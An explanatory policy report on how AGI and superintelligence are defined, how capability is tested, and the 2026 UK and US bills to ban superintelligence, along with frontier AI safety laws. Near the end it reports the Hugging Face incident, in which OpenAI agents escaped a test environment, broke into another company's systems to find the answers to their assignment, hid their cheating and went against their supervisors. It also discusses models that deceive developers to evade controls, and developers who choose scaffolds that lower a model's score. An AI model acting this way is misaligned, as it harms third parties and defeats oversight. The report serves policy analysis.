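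### Scoring AI against a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, scores AI systems against a well-educated adult in ten areas of ability, each worth 10%. A system that scores 100% is AGI. The ten areas come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human ability tests.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
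|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The ten separate scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in reading, writing and mathematics but zero for storing memories, which a tester might check by asking about a film the AI watched last weekend. The paper warns that an AI could score 90% overall but be badly impaired by a zero for memory, so it recommends publishing all ten scores.

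The total also depends on the weights. If a legislator who cares about office work gave 20% to each of four areas, knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, and divided the last 20% equally among the other six, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 79%. The authors acknowledge that their equal weights are only one reasonable choice. They also leave the grading to human judgement, so two testers can give the same AI different scores.

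The paper's treatment of tools is a more basic problem for safety law. It describes search engines and very long prompts as workarounds that hide a weak memory. That is fair for comparing an artificial mind with a human one. But a regulator should want to know what the AI can do with these workarounds, since customers and criminals will use them.

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models are clearly better. On a separate capability index from the research group Epoch AI, the top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 ten months later. But points on that index do not convert into the paper's scores, which are percentages that compare a model with a well-educated adult.

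"A Definition of AGI" distinguishes AGI from AI with particular dangerous capabilities. It defines "pandemic AI" as AI that could engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "cyberwarfare AI" as AI that could run complex attacks on power grids or banks. Either could arrive before or after AGI. A law aimed at those dangers would do better to test for them directly, because an AI with no long-term memory would fall short of the paper's definition of AGI but could still help somebody make a pathogen.

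### How the definition drives the forecast

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) notes that OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Brockman did not claim to have measured Astra against that standard. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and pointed out that it no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. It is probably easier to be relaxed about the term's meaning without those contractual consequences.

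Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts the exchange and agrees with Huang's conclusion but not his reasoning. The consultancy had published its own criteria in August 2025, based on learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It judged that the model Astra had just reached the first of four stages, although Astra did not retain what it learned after a session ended.

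Others put the date much earlier. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, argues that AI became general when it mastered language, because people could then ask it to do almost anything. He and Peter Norvig made this case in 2023. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach disagrees in Musser's article, arguing that a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading.

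In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd compared four prominent definitions in early 2026 and found that AI met none of them. He cited its trouble with projects lasting more than a couple of days, simple web navigation, and people trying to scam it. Some of that evidence is already dated, since OpenAI now markets Astra on its ability to operate browsers and desktop software. His wider point, that an AI can be superhuman at some tasks and worse than almost everyone at others, holds up better. Whether AI counts as AGI therefore depends on how a definition treats its weaknesses.

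In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) about a much stricter milestone. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AI to beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that it happens this century, rather than later or never.

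| Definition | What AI must do | Verdict or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Handle an open-ended range of tasks | Reached by 2023 |
| Forrester, first stage | Learn, collaborate and build tools under close supervision | Reached in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Todd: not reached in early 2026; Brockman: "the AGI era" by September |
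| Morris and colleagues, level 2 | Match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Not reached by September 2025 |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Match a well-educated adult in all ten areas | GPT-5 at 57% in 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |

These people disagree about the technology less than the dates they give suggest. Someone could consistently believe that AGI arrived in 2023 by the first definition and still expect the last milestone in 2050.

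Much of the difference comes from the words "most" and "every". Among 400 occupations, AI would meet a "most" standard when it overtook people in the 201st, but an "every" standard only when it overtook them in the 400th. The second date depends entirely on the last occupation, which might be an obscure one. By then AI could have transformed the economy, and a government that had treated 2050 as its deadline to prepare would be many years late.

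The same problem affects official planning. The US defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 required the Department of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess rival countries' progress, and develop policy for adopting and controlling systems more advanced than today's. The committee's report to Congress is due early in 2027. No company's duties depend on how the committee uses the term, so an imprecise meaning does less harm than it would in a ban. But a forecast that doesn't specify the level of AGI will be of little use to the generals who must plan around it.

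Todd would rather drop the term and ask about specific abilities, such as automating AI research, which he gave about a 25% chance of happening before 2029. This is good advice for legislators too, because if a bill refers to automated AI research, testers at least know which ability to test.

### Where capability tests break

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports on a new version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, whose makers replaced three of ten tests because the leading models had largely mastered them. By Forrester's count, the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles stayed useful for about six months. The EU's definition requires identifying the most advanced models, which a test can no longer do once a dozen models score between 95% and 98%.

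A model's score also depends on the set-up in which it is tested. *PLE* (2026), an engineering test with 85 tasks, ran most models three times in each of seven scaffolds. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored between 31.1% and 43.2%, depending on the scaffold. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 40%, the model would have passed in five scaffolds and failed in two.

Even the ranking changed with the scaffold. Gemini 4 Argon beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by 43.2% to 40.8% in one and lost by 31.1% to 41.9% in another. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, varied much less, from 47.3% to 50.6%, but it also did part of the marking, which a regulator would want a different model to do.

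Most benchmarks are designed on the assumption that developers want high scores. *A Definition of AGI* warns that companies sometimes inflate their results by training on questions very similar to those in the test, and recommends rewording the questions to detect this. Under a legal threshold, however, a developer that wants to avoid regulation benefits from a low score. Rewording the questions won't reveal that a company lowered its score by choosing a poor scaffold or stopping its tests early.

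Timing is a harder problem. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, but by the time they have a reliable result, they have spent most of the money and the weights already exist and could be stolen. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act acknowledges that a model's full range of abilities may be better understood only after it reaches the market. This delay is the best argument for keeping compute as an early warning, despite its faults.

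Regulators may also be unable to run the tests themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US government's review of models before release is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model and demand access to it, but this power does not mean that every model is routinely tested. Until officials use it, they mostly have the developer's own results.

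### Several tests and expert judgement

Supporters of capability tests can answer that the law need not depend on a single benchmark. A regulator could combine several tests, run each in more than one scaffold, and ask independent experts to interpret the results. When a test stops being useful, the regulator could replace it, as the makers of a commercial index do without needing a legislature's approval. Morris and colleagues called for something similar, a "living benchmark" with an agreed way of adding tasks.

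The EU has most of the legal tools it needs for a test based on generality and capability. Article 51 directs the Commission to adopt delegated acts, a type of secondary rule, to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when technology requires it. The European Parliament and the member states normally get three months to object, far less time than a new law takes. The scientific panel supplies expert judgement, and Annex XIII lets the Commission weigh many kinds of evidence together.

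This is a convincing answer to the problem of benchmarks that are no longer useful. It is a partial answer to the problem of scaffolds, because a regulator could use a model's best result across several scaffolds. It doesn't address timing, and it helps with access only if officials insist on it. It also makes the law less predictable, because a company can calculate its own compute to within 30% but can't know in advance how a panel of experts will judge its model.

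A company could also challenge a designation in the EU's courts, where the Commission would have to defend its evidence. A decision resting on one score from one scaffold would be easy to attack. The Commission could protect itself by publishing its tests, scaffolds and marking rules in advance, but it would have to keep some of the questions secret, or developers could train their models on them.

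## Definitions of superintelligence in bills to ban it

In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills that would make it a crime to develop superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the bills to growing fears that powerful systems might escape human control.

The British bill defines superintelligence by whether an AI could defeat or evade the state, while the American bill mainly compares AI with people. Both bills also restrict work that might lead to superintelligence, and these restrictions would probably affect companies well before anyone built a superintelligence.

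### The texts before Parliament and Congress

Alex Sobel's bill is called the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI, drafted it. The group published the bill's text on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and Sobel introduced the bill the next day.

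Parliament's version may differ in detail from the draft that ControlAI circulated, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. No official text seems to be available, and a backbencher can introduce a bill of this kind with little more than a title and supply the text shortly before the first full debate. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes a definition of superintelligence that has "capability" where ControlAI's draft has "capabilities". The difference is trivial, but it suggests that more than one version exists.

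The draft also looks unfinished. Clause 20 sets a fine for an offence under section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9). Section 13(7) only sets how often a minister must review a document. Defence lawyers would raise the error, though a judge might disregard it.

The Commons listed the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for Friday 13 November. By early December there appeared to be no report of a debate. Backbench bills compete for a few Fridays a year, and the Commons never reaches most of them. Pinsent Masons says such bills very rarely become law.

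In the United States, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Between those dates, they changed its definition of superintelligence, which affects how much of today's AI the bill might cover.

### An AI that could overpower the state

Clause 3 of ControlAI's draft defines an AI system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

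The definition depends only on the effect a system could have and doesn't mention intelligence. When Sobel introduced the bill, he described superintelligent AI as "an entity in its own right" that could improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down, but a system can meet the definition without any of these properties.

This test has two advantages. A court would not have to decide which humans to compare the AI with, how many tasks count as "most", or whether a strategy was original. The test also fits the bill's purpose of protecting national security, because it would allow a system that outperformed every living mathematician but could not threaten the state.

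However, the definition covers some systems that hardly anyone would call superintelligent. Clause 2 counts any system as AI if it can adapt its behaviour in ways that its developers did not fully specify, which includes many spam filters. An adaptive cyberweapon that could disable the British army's communications and do nothing else would be an artificial superintelligence under clause 3.

The same goes for some military equipment. The ban binds the Crown and has no exemption for defence, and the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of whom its owners intend to use it against. A swarm of autonomous drones that could defeat a foreign army could presumably also defeat British units.

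The word "circumvent" makes the definition particularly easy to meet. Software that helps smugglers avoid patrols circumvents the police, for example. Such software is excluded only because the definition also requires serious damage to national security, a phrase the draft doesn't define.

It would also be hard to prove that a system meets the definition before it does any damage. Nobody can safely test an AI against the real intelligence services, so a prosecutor would have to rely on simulations and expert opinion. A system could stop meeting the definition without being changed, because better defences might make it harmless. Whether it meets the definition could differ between countries, since a model that Britain could withstand might overwhelm a smaller state. This matters because ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

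Sobel had earlier proposed a different definition in an amendment to give Britain an AI "kill switch". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence as AI that can autonomously "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The "and" means a system must be able to do all three. The bill would therefore cover an AI that could cripple Britain but not disturb the rest of the world, while the amendment would not.

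### Resources, skills and accelerants

Most of the draft's practical effect comes from its rules on "precursors" to superintelligence, which are easier to identify than superintelligence itself. It has separate rules for resources, skills and research goals. The Home Secretary would specify the precursors in regulations, but the draft requires the regulations to include several of them.

ControlAI's draft bill makes reporting on compute compulsory, using the word to mean the capacity of specialised AI chips rather than the number of operations in a training run. Large suppliers designated by the Home Secretary would have to record who their customers are, how much capacity each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. All suppliers would have to report any suspicion that a customer was using their chips to break the law. The draft requires suppliers to report their capacity but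 sets no limit on it, which avoids the problem of a threshold going out of date.

Precursor skills are abilities that suggest an AI is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft requires the Home Secretary to list four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into doing serious harm to themselves or others
- obtaining enough money, credit or revenue to buy infrastructure, services or staff
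- designing, making or procuring dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed drones

The draft counts an AI as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill independently, which it does if the people involved do very little, only supply resources or access, carry out the system's directions, or otherwise lack meaningful control over the important steps. For example, a model qualifies if it needs only a computer and a credit card to carry out a break-in, but not if it needs an expert to guide each step. This test is much better than the Montevideo document's phrase "act autonomously," which is undefined.

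The draft restricts any "material" improvement in these skills, from any starting level. An improvement is material if a qualified expert would consider it a meaningful increase in what the system can do. A developer may therefore face legal trouble if its system goes from poor to mediocre at hacking, but not if the system is already excellent at hacking and stays the same.

Developers would have to take precautions against such improvements by filtering their training data, not rewarding the listed skills in training, and looking for other abilities that might transfer to those skills. The last precaution is the hardest, because a model that gets better at programming will usually get better at finding flaws in other people's programs. A strict rule on transfer would therefore restrict a great deal of ordinary progress. The draft tries to limit this effect by requiring the burden on each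 developer to be proportionate to the risk.

An "accelerant" is a research goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The only required example is automated AI research and development, in which AI systems with "material autonomy" do a substantial part of the work, such as proposing hypotheses, training models, generating data, designing rewards or developing AI chips.

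An AI has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research without a person having specified or approved them before each important stage. A company could therefore comply by having an employee approve the goals, designs and methods before each of these stages.

The draft's rules on skills disregard human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the draft does not repeat those words for accelerants. An employee who approved 50 experimental plans without reading them might therefore keep the whole programme legal.

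### Recklessness and life imprisonment

Clause 7 makes it an offence to intentionally carry out activities designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. Facilitating includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill. It is no defence that the person meant the work to be beneficial, followed a voluntary safety code, or did it as part of research with another purpose.

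Taken literally, the offence covers some ordinary businesses. A security company might train an AI to break into its clients' networks to find weaknesses before criminals do. A retailer might train an agent to run an online shop, and the agent might earn enough to pay for its own servers. Both companies would be deliberately improving a listed skill. The offence could also cover safety testers who build a better scaffold to test how well a model can hack, since the draft applies to systems as well as models. The regulations might provide some relief, but the offence itself exempts none of them.

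A person can also commit the offence recklessly. The prosecution would have to show that there was a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence, and that the person either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have.

Two presumptions make this easier to prove:

- If the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the draft presumes that the risk was substantial.
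- If the developer ignored a prescribed precaution that was materially connected with the risk, that is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

A developer that takes every precaution and still produces a model that is better at hacking therefore has a reasonable defence. But the law would start from the assumption that the model carried a substantial risk of bringing superintelligence closer.

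Individuals could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines while the offence continued. The court would also have to order the company to give up the relevant models, data and hardware, and would normally have them destroyed.

Under clauses 14 and 18, the same penalties apply to automated AI research, whether or not it brings superintelligence closer. These penalties are harsh for an offence that a company can commit simply by pursuing a research goal. Clause 23 would soften them a little by requiring a scheme for people to report accidental results without fear of prosecution, if they had taken prescribed measures to avoid breaking the law.

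The offences apply only to work that takes place at least in substantial part in the United Kingdom. A programme run from Google DeepMind's London offices could therefore be illegal even if its chips were abroad. It would not be an offence for people in Texas to train a model entirely in Texas.

### The American definition and AGI

The 3 September summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as either AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition also covers a system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

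This is a definition of AGI, which the UN panel's May 2025 report defined in almost the same words. As first described, the bill would therefore have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence.

The bill introduced three weeks later has a narrower definition, which excludes systems that only match human performance. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), also use "exceeds" rather than "match or exceed".

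The change makes less difference than it seems to. Computers already recall more facts than people and work faster, so a machine that could do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a person would probably do most of them better. The introduced wording is also close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming humans at most work. The bill would therefore still ban what some leading companies say they are trying to build.

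As with the Montevideo definition, how soon an AI system would meet this one depends on which humans it is compared with, and the meaning of "most domains" depends on who lists the domains. Members of Congress could settle both by naming a comparison group, as the "Levels of AGI" scale does, and having the new Department of Artificial Intelligence publish the list.

The bill's other definition of superintelligence is closer to ControlAI's idea but requires the ability to cause a much bigger catastrophe. As introduced, it covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An AI that could paralyse one country's police and army might not qualify. The September summary had been closer to the British test because it included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment.

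### Precursor traits in the American bill

The American bill also bans systems that have precursors to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to hack into computers by getting round restrictions, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

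A system with any one of the traits would fall under the ban. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, and deployment inside a company would also be banned. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

Some of the traits are very common. Any chatbot that can write a convincing lie has some capacity to deceive humans, and so does a program that bluffs at poker. A sensible official would not prosecute anyone over a poker program, but a criminal law should not rely on officials' good judgment. American courts might also object to phrases such as "could lead to" and "greatly accelerate", because the Constitution bars criminal laws that leave people guessing what they mean.

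The bill's list of traits covers a lot of current AI. In their own press release, the sponsors wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, and both traits are on the list. This is a better objection than the one in Reason, which is that the bill punishes people for what a system might do and not for harm it has done. That is weak as a general objection, because many laws forbid dangerous things before they hurt anyone, and a law against destroying humanity would be of little use if it applied only afterwards. The sponsors compare their maximum sentence of 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

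The bill's temporary pause applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies could then apply for a charter to build advanced AI. But models with a precursor trait would still be illegal, so many leading models would stay banned unless developers could remove the trait. According to the summary, the department would supervise such removals. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. The 10²⁵ threshold is consistent with that, but the ban on precursor traits is more likely than the pause to stop a leading model.

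### A frontier model and a research programme

If the two bills were law in December 2026 and a company sold a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model would probably not be superintelligent under the British draft. The strongest evidence that it might qualify is the Hugging Face incident, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment during a safety exercise and into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their human supervisors' instructions. The agents seriously evaded human control, but their supervisors were not a police force or an army, and the attack did not seriously damage British security.

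The incident is much stronger evidence of a precursor skill, because the agents broke into a real company without meaningful human direction. The model's developer could keep selling it in Britain, since the draft doesn't prohibit a system just for having a precursor skill. The legal risk would come with the next version, because the presumption of substantial risk would apply if that version were meaningfully better at hacking.

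The American bill does not make clear whether the model is superintelligent. The model would beat a typical adult at mathematics, programming and translation, but perhaps not at managing a project for a month. The precursor ban is clearer, because it forbids the company to keep the model, even for internal use, if the model can hack as the sponsors say current models can.

Suppose the company sets up research programmes in London and San Francisco. AI agents propose experiments, write the training code, run it and choose what to try next. Employees review the results monthly. No superintelligence exists, and the agents may never produce one.

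The London programme would be illegal under clause 14 from its first day, because the agents determine the methods and nobody approves each important stage in advance. The draft prohibits pursuing the goal, so the managers could face life imprisonment even if the agents did the research badly.

In San Francisco, the agents' abilities would matter instead. The company would break the law by possessing them if they could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Otherwise, this trait would not apply to them.

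METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. As Reason points out, people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

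| Question | ControlAI's UK draft | US bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model superintelligent? | Probably not | Depends on the people and tasks in the comparison |
| Does it have a listed precursor? | Yes, if it can hack independently | Yes, by the sponsors' account of current models |
| Can the company keep selling it? | Yes, but improving its hacking is risky | No |
| Is the research programme legal? | No, unless people approve each important stage in advance | Not if its agents can automate or greatly accelerate AI research |
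| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |

Human approval would therefore exempt the programme in London from the ban, but not the one in San Francisco. The British approach seems better on this point, because people's main worry about automated research is losing human control of it. But it would work only if the approval were more than a formality, which the draft does not require.

### Moratorium, enforcement and the Warnock analogy

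The House of Lords had been debating superintelligence for months before Sobel's bill. In a written answer in November 2025, the government spokesperson Baroness Lloyd of Effra said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI and superintelligence, but that people must take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She added that existing rules apply to AI in the UK.

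In a speech on 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and promote an international agreement to prohibit it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer compared the danger to the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI will not let anyone switch it off. Sobel's bill later had the same domestic and international aims.

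Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, argued for a moratorium. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government replied on 26 January that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable. The government relied instead on its AI Security Institute to identify new risks as frontier AI developed.

Disagreement over the definition of superintelligence should not stop Parliament from legislating, because a law can define the word for its own purposes, as ControlAI's draft does. But the disagreement is a good reason to hesitate over a criminal ban, because a person facing life imprisonment needs to know exactly what the law forbids.

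Lord Tarassenko, an engineer and crossbench peer, objected that a moratorium would be unenforceable. ControlAI's draft partly addresses this objection. Its register of compute customers would help officials find large projects, and inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its systems without letting the company record their methods. The harder part of the objection remains, because a British law cannot stop work in America or China, and cheaper training keeps making projects smaller and easier to hide. To address this, the draft would require the government to seek an international ban.

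Peers also discussed the Warnock committee as a possible model. The committee, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, examined fertility treatment and embryo research and reported in 1984. It recommended that scientists not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, and that a public authority license the research. Parliament put both recommendations into law in 1990.

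The analogy is encouraging in one way, because the committee could recommend a workable rule without resolving the deep disagreement about when an embryo becomes a person. The rule was a time limit, which anyone could check with a calendar.

Superintelligence has no equivalent of the 14-day limit on embryo research. Training compute is the most obvious candidate, but the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling, whereas embryos still develop at the same speed as they did in 1984. Automated research might be a better threshold because inspectors could observe it, though someone would still have to decide how much human involvement is enough for research not to count as automated.

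### The parliamentarians' letter and the government's refusal

The more than 70 MPs and peers who supported Sobel's bill argued for it in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Stan reported that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, but it did not rule out all new law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks.

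Sobel belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who recognise superintelligence as a threat to global and national security. They support ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A general call like this is easier to support than a particular bill, partly because it does not have to specify where superintelligence begins.

A researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and a software engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the American bill, the engineer in a personal capacity. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

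### Trump's "superintelligence" and Casar's narrower ban

President Trump used the word much more broadly, to mean AI in general. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake", Roll Call reported. He added that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". There is no sign that he formally proposed the change of name to the UN.

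The suggestion would not change the legal meaning of either bill, because each defines the term. It could still confuse public debate. If people started to use "superintelligence" for AI in general, a ban on superintelligence would sound like a ban on chatbots and medical scanners.

By November, Casar had narrowed his focus to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He posted "Ban RSI", then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican support. Asked how the skinny bill would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

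A narrower bill would avoid the comparison with humans and the long list of traits, but it would need its own definition. ControlAI's draft offers a starting point with its list of research activities and its test of prior human approval. Casar would need to add that the approval must be more than a formality and decide whether to ban research that people supervise closely but AI makes many times faster.

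## National proposals on testing, reporting and powers to halt models

A government can require developers to publish safety plans, allow outside testing, report accidents and, in an emergency, stop using a model, all without banning advanced AI. The European Union and California already impose some of these duties, and New York will do so from January 2027. Britain has no law aimed at frontier developers. A bill is before the US Congress, and Anthropic has written a competing draft.

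### The laws already in force

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but only to models released from that date on. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The European Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026.

The Act states the duties broadly, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, have to show this some other way.

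| Law | Duties apply from | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
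| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The main federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would place some duties on every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and others on "large" and "very large" developers. It measures their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules.

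### Published safety plans

California requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the risk, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not follow it. This gives developers a reason to promise little, for example by setting a lax danger threshold, because they risk a penalty if they set a strict one and fail to keep to it.

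Signatories to the EU's Code commit to more. They must write a framework, plus a report on each model that poses systemic risk, and send both to the Commission. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The public sees at most a summary of these documents.

The FRONTIER Act follows California's approach but lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for what companies promise in their frameworks. Its penalties are also much heavier. They are capped at $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that ignored its framework for three months could owe about $90 million.

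Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would also have to publish a report that included the results of its risk assessments when it released a new or substantially modified model. It could redact trade secrets and security details if it justified each redaction and sent the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

### Government testers and independent verifiers

A safety plan is a company's own account of its precautions, so somebody else has to check it. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model for this purpose. A company that refuses access risks the same fine as one that breaks the other rules.

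Britain's AI Security Institute tests models only with the developers' consent, which has worked reasonably well so far. According to Parallel Parliament, a minister told Parliament that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos. But a company could stop cooperating without breaking any law.

The FRONTIER Act relies on private firms instead of government testers, and it has two separate checks:

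- **A compliance audit**, once a year, for large developers. The auditor reports on whether the company followed its own framework.
- **Independent verification**, for very large developers. A verifier licensed by the Under Secretary reports at least every six months on whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough.

Verification is the more important of the two, because a company can follow a bad plan perfectly. It also covers models the company uses only in-house. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this design in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, arguing that licensing experts to judge each company's plan is more flexible than writing technical standards into law.

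The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps are adequate. The first report could take a long time to arrive, because the Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

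To be "good enough", the precautions must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $100 billion a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. At $13 million per life, roughly the figure American transport officials use, the ten expected deaths a year cost $130 million, so the model passes. At that probability, it would fail only if the accident killed more than about 770,000 people.

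The Act does not prescribe this arithmetic, and a verifier might give more weight to disasters. But verifiers will be experts on AI model safety, and nothing suggests they will be good at estimating a model's benefits to the whole economy. This test also allows more danger from a model that is more useful.

Verifiers may also lack independence, because each developer would choose its own. To address this, the Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding and would revoke the licence of any verifier that approves models later found to be inadequately protected. However, it would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so the main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence.

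The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that companies objected to the auditing rules in the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from which the bill grew. They complained about an "aggressive auditing regime" and about sharing data.

### What counts as an incident

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadlines, which get most of the attention. California counts the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model only if it leads to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops this condition, so a company would have to report either event even if nobody was hurt. That is a considerable improvement, because near misses are the least harmful source of evidence about what might go wrong.

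Both texts also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This is probably the only category in California's law that would cover an escape like the one at Hugging Face.

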